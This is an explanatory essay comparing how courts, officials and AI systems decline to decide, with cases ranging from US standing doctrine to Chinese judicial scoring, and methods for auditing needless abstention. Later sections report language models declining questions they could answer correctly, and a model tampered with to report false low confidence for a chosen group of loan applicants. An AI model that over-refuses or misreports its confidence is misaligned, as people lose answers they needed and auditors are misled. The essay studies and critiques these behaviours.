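A court may leave a question unanswered because it lacks the legal authority to hear the case, or because it has the authority but chooses not to reach that question. A judge may also avoid a ruling for fear that a higher court will reverse it, since judges, like regulators, can suffer when their mistakes become public. Only this last behaviour should change when the penalty for error changes.

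### Cases a court has no power to hear

Federal courts in the United States require a claimant to have standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two of its members had visited the habitats of threatened animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return. The Supreme Court held that they faced no imminent injury because they had no definite travel plans, so it did not decide whether the rule was lawful. One justice suggested that buying plane tickets might have been enough. Tickets would not have made the legal question easier, so doubt about the answer evidently wasn't why the Court declined to decide it.

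The political question doctrine is closer to an admission of not knowing. It leaves some disputes to the elected branches, either because the Constitution assigns them there or because courts have no legal standard for resolving them. *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) concerned electoral maps that favoured the party that drew them. In North Carolina, Republicans had won 10 of 13 seats with about 53% of the vote. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that federal courts had no manageable standard for deciding how much partisanship was too much, and it ordered the claims dismissed. The dissenting justices replied that lower courts had already found a workable test and that the majority was giving up authority it had.

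### Questions a court chooses not to reach

The US Supreme Court chooses most of its cases. It receives several thousand petitions a year and hears about 60, and it takes a case if four of the nine justices want to. In 1950, it declined to review *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show*, in which Maryland's highest court had overturned the contempt convictions of radio stations that broadcast a murder suspect's confession before his trial. Justice Frankfurter explained in a separate opinion that such a refusal means only that fewer than four justices thought the case should be heard. It doesn't indicate which side was right. The stations still won because the lower court's ruling stood.

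*Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936) is the usual source for the rule against deciding constitutional questions unnecessarily. Shareholders of a power company sued to stop it from dealing with a federal agency that sold electricity from a dam. The Court held that the Constitution allowed the government to sell the power. Justice Brandeis agreed with the result but thought the Court should not have decided the constitutional question, because the shareholders had no right to challenge their company's business decision. He listed seven rules for avoiding constitutional rulings. The best known is that a court should not decide a case on constitutional grounds if it can decide it on ordinary legal grounds.

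Under that rule, a court leaves a question unanswered but still resolves the dispute. Brandeis cited a 1909 case in which a railway challenged Kentucky's limits on its freight rates under both state law and the federal Constitution. The Court found that the state commission had exceeded its powers under state law, so the railway won and the Court did not decide the constitutional questions. People in similar disputes elsewhere are worse off, because they have to wait for a general ruling.

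Sometimes the parties have to wait as well. In *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Pullman Co.* (1941), black railway porters and several rail companies challenged an order that only white conductors could run sleeping cars. The Court called the porters' constitutional complaint substantial, but sent the parties to the Texas courts to find out whether the order was valid under state law. Lawyers call this "abstention", and for AI systems it would be called deferral. Abstaining may have kept the Court from guessing wrongly about Texas law, but the porters had to litigate again to get an answer.

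### Bickel's passive virtues and Gunther's reply

The constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel gave the classic defence of declining to decide in *The Passive Virtues* (1961). He argued that the Supreme Court can strike down a challenged law, uphold it, or do neither. Upholding a bad law lends it the Court's authority, while striking it down sets unelected judges against an elected legislature, possibly before the public will accept the result. By doing neither, the Court can keep its principles intact and leave room for political debate. It can avoid a ruling on the law by using standing and similar doctrines, or by choosing not to hear the case.

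The hardest example is *Naim v. Naim*. A Virginia court had annulled the marriage of a Chinese man and a white woman under the state's ban on interracial marriage. The case reached the Supreme Court in 1955, a year after the Court ruled against segregated schools, and some justices feared that a ruling on marriage would strengthen resistance to integration. The Court first sent the case back because of supposed gaps in the record. When Virginia's highest court refused to cooperate, the justices dismissed the appeal. The Court did not strike down such bans until 1967.

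Gerald Gunther (1964), another constitutional scholar, attacked Bickel's argument in *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"*. He agreed that courts may decline cases for legal reasons, but courts must also follow the law on which cases they have to hear. At the time, the law gave the losing party in a case like *Naim* a right of appeal, so in his view the Court had no legal basis for dismissing the appeal. He summed up Bickel's position as "100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". After the dismissal, the annulment stood and Virginia went on enforcing its ban, so declining without a principle was itself a decision, but one the Court didn't have to justify.

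The penalty in Bickel's reasoning is the political retaliation the Court feared, which a correct ruling could provoke as easily as a wrong one. If restraint protected school integration, it may have benefited many people, but that is hard to verify, and it harmed couples like the Naims. Gunther seems to have the stronger argument about *Naim*, but his objection is much weaker when the Court turns down a petition that the law leaves it free to refuse.

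### The duty to decide

Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for denial of justice. A judge who keeps refusing after a warning or order from a superior risks a fine of €7,500 and a ban from public office for five to 20 years.

The article dates from 1804 and ended a practice of the Revolution. A law of 1790 had required courts to ask the legislature whenever they thought a statute needed interpreting, so the parties had to wait for politicians to settle their dispute. The drafters of the Code accepted that no legislature could foresee every case and expected judges to fill the gaps.

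A judge can meet the duty to decide without being confident of the answer. If the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. If no statute fits, the judge can reason from general principles or similar cases. Courts can therefore always produce a ruling, whereas a language model that lacks a fact has no such fallback. French judges don't face a fine simply because an appeal court disagrees with them, so the formal penalty is larger for refusing to decide than for an honest error. Under the threshold formula, a judge who considered only these penalties would always rule.

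Article 4 bars French courts only from refusing to decide because the law provides no answer. They still reject claims from people with no legal interest in the matter and dismiss cases that belong in another court.

### A court that could not conclude

The International Court of Justice came close to declining to decide in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons. Several governments urged the court not to answer, but it voted 13 to 1 to accept the request. On the same day, it refused a similar request from the World Health Organization because the legality of weapons was outside the WHO's remit.

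The court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it said it could not conclude definitively whether this would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The 14 judges split evenly on the paragraph containing these statements, which passed on the president's casting vote.

Lawyers call such a finding a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Judge Higgins, who dissented, objected that the court should not have declared one, since its task was to apply general rules even where no rule dealt specifically with the weapon. Judge Vereshchetin defended the paragraph, arguing that a court giving advice should not invent law that states have not made. He thought the court might well have had to fill the gap if it had been deciding a dispute between two states. An advisory opinion binds nobody and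 leaves no claimant without a remedy, so a statement that the law is unsettled can itself be useful information.

But disagreement among the judges, as well as uncertainty about the law, may explain why the court didn't decide. The seven judges who voted against the paragraph did so for conflicting reasons. Three thought that nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances, while others thought the court had gone too far towards prohibition or should have given a definite answer. A group can fail to reach a conclusion even if most of its members are sure of their own. Readers of the opinion can't easily tell how much of the court's uncertainty came from such disagreement.

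### Judges scored by their reversals

Unlike these judges, many judges in China lose pay or promotion when another court disagrees with them. Minzner (2009), in *Judicial Disciplinary Systems for Incorrectly Decided Cases*, traces the Chinese practice of disciplining judges for legal errors back to imperial times. By the 2000s, local courts were including "incorrectly decided cases" in their annual performance targets.

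Minzner argues that these penalties encourage judges to ask their superiors or a higher court how to rule, a practice called *qingshi* (requesting instructions). This protects the judge, because a higher court is unlikely to reverse a ruling it suggested. But the losing party may then appeal to a court that has already formed a view without hearing from either side. The judge hands the hard case to someone else, as an AI system does when it defers, but the parties may never learn who decided it.

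In 2011 China's Supreme People's Court introduced a national scoring system with 31 indices, grouped under fairness, efficiency and impact. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, the system's two main measures are the speed of closing cases and a low rate of reversal. Kinkel and Hurst (2015), in *The Judicial Cadre Evaluation System in China*, studied the system during nearly 15 months of fieldwork in six cities. They found that it led court leaders to press judges to resolve disputes as fast as possible without unduly angering the litigants or anyone else.

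A mediated settlement closes a case without a judgment that could be reversed. The scoring system also rewarded courts for a high mediation rate, so they gained credit by abstaining and avoided the risk of losing points on a judgment.

In 2012, a busy court in a wealthy coastal city circulated newsletters among its judges that show how strong the pressure to avoid reversals was. Higher courts had reversed or sent back 102 of its cases over five quarters. That was only 0.65% of the total, but it put the court last in its city, and rankings mattered more than absolute scores. Kinkel and Hurst report that a court in Shenzhen had a limit of 12%, although this may be a share of appealed cases rather than of all cases.

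The same newsletters suggest that some recorded mediations never took place. When parties settled privately and withdrew their case, the court urged judges to record the settlement as court mediation, because the mediation rate had a weight of 12% in the score and the withdrawal rate only 5%. This raised the mediation rate without resolving any more disputes, so a rising rate is weak evidence that judges were avoiding judgments.

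Some judges also delayed decisions by suspending the six-month time limit on a case, because they expected an appeal whichever way they ruled. But when the court's leaders examined 200 overdue cases, they found illegitimate reasons for the delay in only about 6%. Almost half had acceptable reasons but incomplete paperwork, and the rest were in order. The leaders had a strong incentive to blame individual judges for the backlog, so the low figure suggests that deliberate stalling was uncommon there.

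Courts also protected their records by turning people away. Before the 2011 system, Chinese courts reported the number of cases they closed as a share of those they accepted. In many parts of China, it became difficult to file a case after October because the court was unlikely to finish it by the end of the year. Courts were penalised for unfinished work rather than for error, but their figures did not include the people they turned away.

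Reversals are also an unreliable measure of error. The coastal court reviewed 16 of its cases that the higher court had reversed or sent back in early 2012, and rated its own judges' work "satisfactory" in eight of them. It claimed that the higher court had returned one traffic case to keep itself out of trouble after a defendant's sister sent complaint letters to everyone. The coastal court was not neutral, because it was defending its ranking. Still, if appeal judges also respond to complaints, a trial judge can lose points for a sound ruling that upset someone.

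### What changed after 2014

The Supreme People's Court abandoned the scoring system at the end of 2014, partly at the request of lower courts. The national scores had risen almost every year, but the court complained that they no longer reflected reality. Some judges have since said that little changed in practice, because their superiors still press them to close old cases.

Formal discipline now depends more on fault, and a reversal alone doesn't meet the standard for it. According to China Justice Observer, a legal news site, the committees established under the 2019 Judges Law examine deliberate violations of the law and wrongful judgments that resulted from gross negligence and had serious consequences. Rules issued in December 2021 allow a judge to ask for reconsideration or appeal without risking a heavier punishment. *A typology of judicial liability for error in Chinese courts*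 (2021), based on fieldwork with frontline judges, likewise classifies errors by cause and by the severity of their consequences.

At the same time, judges have become more personally responsible for their decisions. They used to need a superior's approval for their judgments, which exposed them to pressure but also meant they shared the blame. By official estimates, judges or panels now sign off more than 98% of cases without further supervision, and they remain accountable for those decisions for life. China Justice Observer also reports that the Supreme People's Court issued new evaluation guidelines in November 2021, with different indicators for each level of court.

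Courts also review finished cases internally, often those that a higher court changed. In many urban courts, judges earn one point for closing 100 cases without a reversal or retrial. At one basic-level court, a judge loses two points for a minor error, as many as 200 such cases earn. If each well-handled case counts as 1 on the scale of Chow's rule, L = 200 and the correctness threshold is 200/201, or 99.5%. Judges can rarely be that certain in a contested lawsuit. A settlement that counts as a closed case would earn the same credit without risking the penalty.

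In practice, judges do not automatically lose points when a judgment is changed. That court issued 169 reviews between 2020 and 2022, mostly of judgments that the intermediate court had changed. The intermediate court initially identified a mistake in more than 60% of them, but the trial court's own leaders made the final decision and cleared the judge in 95 cases, or 56%. They often attributed the reversal to a difference of opinion. Most of the mistakes they confirmed were "flaws", for which judges lose fewer points than for errors.

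One review shows why judges still seek instructions. A judge had ruled that a defendant did not have to repay a penalty of 2 million yuan, and the intermediate court reversed the ruling in harsh terms. The judge explained that he had consulted both the high court and an intermediate court beforehand. The reviewers found no error or flaw on his part, and the consultation may well be the reason. In another case, the reviewers recorded a major flaw against a judge for miswriting one character of a plaintiff's name.

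Judges also become dependent on the reviewers who have the power to clear them. Frontline judges believe that reviewers treat cooperative colleagues more leniently than difficult ones. If they are right, a judge may try to please senior colleagues as well as the appeal court. The reform would then give judges another reason not to decide for themselves, although it was intended to let them do so.

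### Do American trial judges avoid reversal?

US federal trial judges have life tenure and a salary that Congress cannot cut. A reversal may embarrass them and send the case back to them, but it doesn't reduce their pay. If they still changed their rulings to avoid reversal, that would mean reputation alone is a strong incentive.

The best evidence that judges take more care when reversal is more likely comes from criminal sentencing. Schanzenbach and Tiller (2007), in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, compared two ways judges could change a sentence. A judge could make a finding of fact, such as the amount of drugs involved, which appeal courts rarely disturb, or openly depart from the guidelines, which appeal courts could review more closely. The use of departures depended on whether the trial judge and the appeal court had similar political leanings, while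 the use of factual findings did not. This is what one would expect if the risk of reversal influenced judges. However, Schanzenbach and Tiller inferred judges' preferences from the party of the president who appointed them, which is a crude measure.

*What Do Federal District Judges Want?* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2012) found that trial judges published fewer opinions where the appeal court was politically mixed and its reaction therefore harder to predict. The judges still decided the cases, but made less of their reasoning public.

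Other studies found no effect. Higgins and Rubin (1980), in *Judicial Discretion*, found no sign that frequent reversals harmed a trial judge's chances of promotion, which removes one of the more obvious reasons to fear them. Klein and Hume (2003) tested the theory on federal appeal judges in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*. If those judges followed the Supreme Court out of fear, they should have followed it more closely in cases it was more likely to review, but they did not do so in cases about police searches. They may have followed precedent because they thought it was their job.

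There is even less evidence on settlement. Settled cases are seldom appealed, so a judge who dislikes reversal has a reason to encourage settlement, which federal rules allow. But a judge with too many cases also has a reason to encourage it, and most civil cases end without a trial anyway. No published study seems to have separated the two motives. A study could do so by following the same trial judges before and after new appointments to the appeal court above them, since these appointments can change the risk of reversal without changing the workload.

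## How can justified abstention be told from avoidance of hard cases?

Abstention is avoidance when confidence in the answer is below the decision-maker's threshold for answering but above the lower threshold that would suit the people served. The formula t = (L − c)/(1 + L) gives both thresholds.

Suppose a benefits office and its applicants each gain 1 point when an AI system answers correctly. The office loses 9 points for each error and nothing when the system declines, so it does better with an answer only if the chance of being right is above 9/10 = 0.9. Applicants lose 3 points from an error and 1 from getting no answer, so their threshold is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Both do better with an answer that has a 95% chance of being right, and without one that has a 30% chance. At 70%, the office does better if the system declines, but applicants score an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 with an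 answer and −1 without one.

Suppose the office has 100 cases. Its chance of answering correctly is 95% in 40 of them, 70% in another 30 and 30% in the remaining 30. If it answers only the first 40, it gets 2 wrong on average, an error rate of 5%. If it used the applicants' threshold, it would answer 70 and get 11 wrong on average, an error rate of 16%. Applicants would be 24 points better off in total, but the office's published error rate would be about three times as high.

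An office that underestimated its own accuracy might decline the same 30 cases even if it wasn't trying to protect its record. That would be over-abstention, and changing the incentives would not fix it. An auditor therefore has to find out whether the declined cases were worth answering and why the office declined them.

### Cases with no outcome

The 30 cases the office should have answered are much harder to find than its 2 errors, because a declined case often leaves no outcome to check. For example, if a surgeon turns a patient away, nobody learns how the operation would have gone.

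*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this gap in bail decisions. The court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases them beforehand. Jailing someone is a decision rather than an abstention, but it hides the outcome in the same way. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias, a closely related and long-standing problem in medicine. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing.

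D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a company that made small loans. When an AI system and a loan officer disagreed about a loan, the company could check which was right only if the officer had approved it, because otherwise there was no repayment to observe. A default is visible and loses the lender money, whereas a wrong refusal hurts the applicant and goes unseen.

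Suppose the system would approve 100 applicants whom the officers refused. It makes 100 fewer errors than the officers if all 100 applicants would have repaid, and 100 more if all would have defaulted. The company's records may not narrow this range, since officers can act on information they don't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets an exact answer only by assuming, among other things, that the decision was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts.

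### Designs that get round the problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction, which compares lenient and strict judges. It works when courts assign cases more or less at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. An algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If 7 of those 10 failed to return, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people released and 11 failures, three fewer than under the strict judge. Every outcome in this comparison is known, but the method can't show whether the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have returned.

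In the same figures, moving from the strict judge to the lenient one adds 10 releases and 4 failures, so about 60% of the additional releases go well. Whether the strict judge is too cautious depends on how harmful a failure is compared with jailing someone who would have returned.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports a policy simulation that used the near-random assignment of judges. It found that using an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without more people in jail, or reduce the jail population by 42% without more crime. The gain comes from ranking defendants better, so the second figure is not proof that judges jail people to protect themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues think a key problem is that judges treat noise as signal. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violent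 crime in particular.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also use random assignment, proposing to randomise whether the human decision-maker sees an AI recommendation. In the lending example, suppose officers without AI approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 default. Officers with AI approve 650 of another 1,000, and 62 default. The officers without AI therefore approved 540 good borrowers, and those with AI approved 588. Since both groups of applicants contain about the same number of good borrowers, the officers with AI wrongly refused about 48 fewer, although the total number of good borrowers refused in each group is unknown.

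An agency could test for avoidance by shielding a random half of its officials from blame for honest errors. If the shielded officials accepted more cases than the others and most of the additional cases went well, officials had probably been withholding useful answers from the public for fear of blame. The test assumes that a case's outcome depends on the decision and not on how the official reached it.

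### Making a model answer what it declined

The check is easier with an AI model, because a developer can rerun the model on the same case without the option to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) did this with questions where a random guess would be right half the time. The models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had previously declined. That accuracy justifies answering at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9, so developers still have to judge how harmful errors are when they use a forced-answer test.

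Low average accuracy across all declined cases can also hide a group that the model should have answered. In Moon's tests, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at a stated threshold of 0.5. When forced to answer those 483, it was right only 32% of the time, which seems to justify its caution. But across the 12 model versions in the study, a recalibrated confidence score selected an average of 46% of the same 500 questions, and 71% of the answers to those were right. An auditor should therefore sort the forced answers by confidence and look for a group accurate enough to have been worth giving.

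Outside auditors often see only the answers that a company's system gives. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, show that auditors can still estimate the system's accuracy on all cases, including those it declines, provided that it has some chance of answering every case. In their example, a classifier gets all 50 easy cases right, declines 40 of the 50 hard ones and gets 8 of the other 10 right. If those 10 were a random sample of the hard cases, it would have got about 40 of the 50 right. The estimate is rough because the sample is so small, and 8 correct answers out of 10 would be compatible with an accuracy from 44% to 97% on the hard cases.

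If the classifier always declined hard cases, no amount of data would show how well it could have answered them. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to supply a system with a small, agreed chance of answering any case. If that chance were 1%, an auditor would need about 10,000 hard cases to see 100 answers. In dangerous settings, the system could send these answers only to the auditor.

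High accuracy on the declined cases shows that the classifier is good but that many of its abstentions were unnecessary. Choe and colleagues compare the first classifier with one that is right on only 60% of the hard cases. The second would have got 16 of its 40 declined cases wrong, against 8 for the first, so its abstentions were better justified. Condessa and colleagues proposed a score in 2017 that counts a withheld wrong answer as a success, and it gives the second classifier 72 and the first 66.

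### Reviews, reasons and changes in the penalty

An official can't come to the same case fresh a second time, so an auditor has to review a random sample of the cases that the official declined. A sample of 100 estimates the share of declined cases worth answering to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5. Complaints are a poor substitute because many people don't know they had grounds to complain. The auditor can mix in cases that the official accepted, so that reviewers don't know which ones were declined.

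Reviewers may have to estimate an outcome that was never observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates, which it treats as useful but imperfect, for patients who had a cardiac arrest, because treatment decisions can leave no record of whether a patient would have recovered. If the experts face the same threat of blame as the original doctors, they may be cautious in the same way.

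Requiring reasons for abstention helps most when someone can check them. It is easy to verify that "the scan is blurred" but hard to verify that "the case is too uncertain". Models' own explanations are weak evidence. In the study that removed the "Unknown" option, the models attributed 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions to the question, although they could answer many of those questions. Some systems give no reason, as *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found when a safety filter blocked many requests to Claude Opus 5.5.

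Comparing how often officials decline cases under different penalties tests their motive. If only an official's own penalty for errors rises, the public harm from an error stays the same, so an official who considered only that harm would decline the same cases as before. A rise in declined cases therefore suggests avoidance, as with the fall in arrests by the Los Angeles police.

A language model should decline more when its prompt states a higher penalty, so an auditor has to check whether other wording in the prompt has a larger effect than the penalty on how often the model declines. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% after Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words".

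### Claimed uncertainty as cover for refusal

An institution could also use abstention to turn away people it doesn't want to serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that labels some applicants "uncertain" and sends them into a long, demanding review. Many give up, so regulators see few rejections. The paper shows that an institution can make a model report low confidence for a chosen group while its answers stay as accurate as before, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the manipulation.

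They propose checking calibration instead. An auditor supplies cases with known answers and compares the model's confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. A cryptographic proof shows that the scores come from the model in use, without revealing how the model works. In a test on loan data, the tampering affected about 2% of cases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but at the confidence level of the affected group it was 11 points. The proof took under half a second per case for this small model and over five minutes for one that estimated age from photographs.

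The auditor's cases must include enough people from the affected group for the gap to show. Poor calibration can also have innocent causes, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further. A lender that reported its confidence honestly would pass the audit even if it declined everyone below 0.9 when a cut-off of 0.5 would serve applicants better. An auditor therefore also needs to know the cut-off and the reasons for it.

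### AI systems, officials and courts compared

| | AI systems | Officials | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the penalty for error? | Developers and operators, through training, tests and cut-offs | Superiors, legislators and, for politicians, voters | Higher courts and, in some countries, performance reviews |
| Who sees errors? | Users who can check the answer, and testers | People harmed by them, if they know | The losing party and the appeal court |
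| Who sees declined cases? | The user, and the operator if it keeps records | Often only the person turned away, sometimes nobody | The parties, and the public if the court publishes its order |
| What happens by default? | The user gets no answer, or someone else takes the case | The existing situation continues | The law or the lower court's ruling usually stands |
| Is there a duty to decide? | Usually not | It depends on the law governing the office | Often, within the court's jurisdiction, though some courts choose their cases |

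The first row is often hard to fill in for a particular AI product. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studies refusals in conversations about mental health, describes how companies design those refusals as largely opaque. A company may also have less to fear from errors than the table suggests. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how disclaimers and terms of service shift responsibility to users. A company protected this way might give answers that its users would be better off without, rather than avoid hard cases.

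The comparison between AI systems and human decision-makers fails in two ways. First, as D'Amour points out, researchers can apply an AI system to past cases, but they can't see how a loan officer who had AI help would have decided the same case without it. Second, an operator can set a model's cut-off directly, whereas an agency can only influence its officials through rules and incentives.

A model also has no career to protect, so asking whether it fears blame makes little sense. But if a developer trains it with a penalty of 9 for errors and none for declining, the reward favours avoiding hard cases, as the benefits office's incentives do. Choosing between models by error rate alone can also favour avoidance. The people who set the rewards and the cut-off do have reputations and profits to protect, so an audit should examine whose losses they counted.

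### Remedies

A minimum coverage requirement is the simplest remedy. In the example at the start, requiring the office to answer 70% of cases would produce exactly the answers that applicants need. But suppose the next 100 cases are harder, and the office has a 95% chance of being right on 20 of them, 70% on 30 and 30% on 50. It would have to answer 20 cases from the last group, and applicants would lose 0.8 points on each, on average. The office could also meet its target by discouraging difficult applicants from applying, much as some Chinese courts stopped accepting cases late in the year.

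A penalty for declining adapts to the mix of cases. To lower the office's threshold to 0.5, the penalty c must satisfy (9 − c)/10 = 0.5, so c is 4 points. Applicants lose only 1 point when they get no answer, but c must also offset the office's exaggerated penalty for errors. Lowering the error penalty to 3 and deducting 1 point for declining would have the same effect. If c were 6, the threshold would fall to 0.3 and the office would give answers that applicants would be better off without. An AI operator can instead set the cut-off directly at 0.5 on a well-calibrated confidence score, but someone, preferably not the operator alone, still has to estimate the users' losses.

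Whether a deadline stops a decision-maker from declining by delay depends on what happens when time runs out. If a benefit application that isn't decided in time counts as refused, an official can still refuse it by doing nothing. If it counts as approved, the official has to decide to refuse it, and the public bears the loss when an unqualified applicant is approved because the office was busy. A deadline can also push people into hasty answers, so it suits routine cases better than ones that need more evidence.

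Random review of refusals is slower and more expensive than a quota, but it can distinguish a hard case from one that was merely risky for the decision-maker. It works only if a needless refusal counts against the decision-maker just as an error does. Reviewers also need protection from blame when a case they would have accepted turns out badly, or they will have the same reason as the decision-maker to favour refusal.
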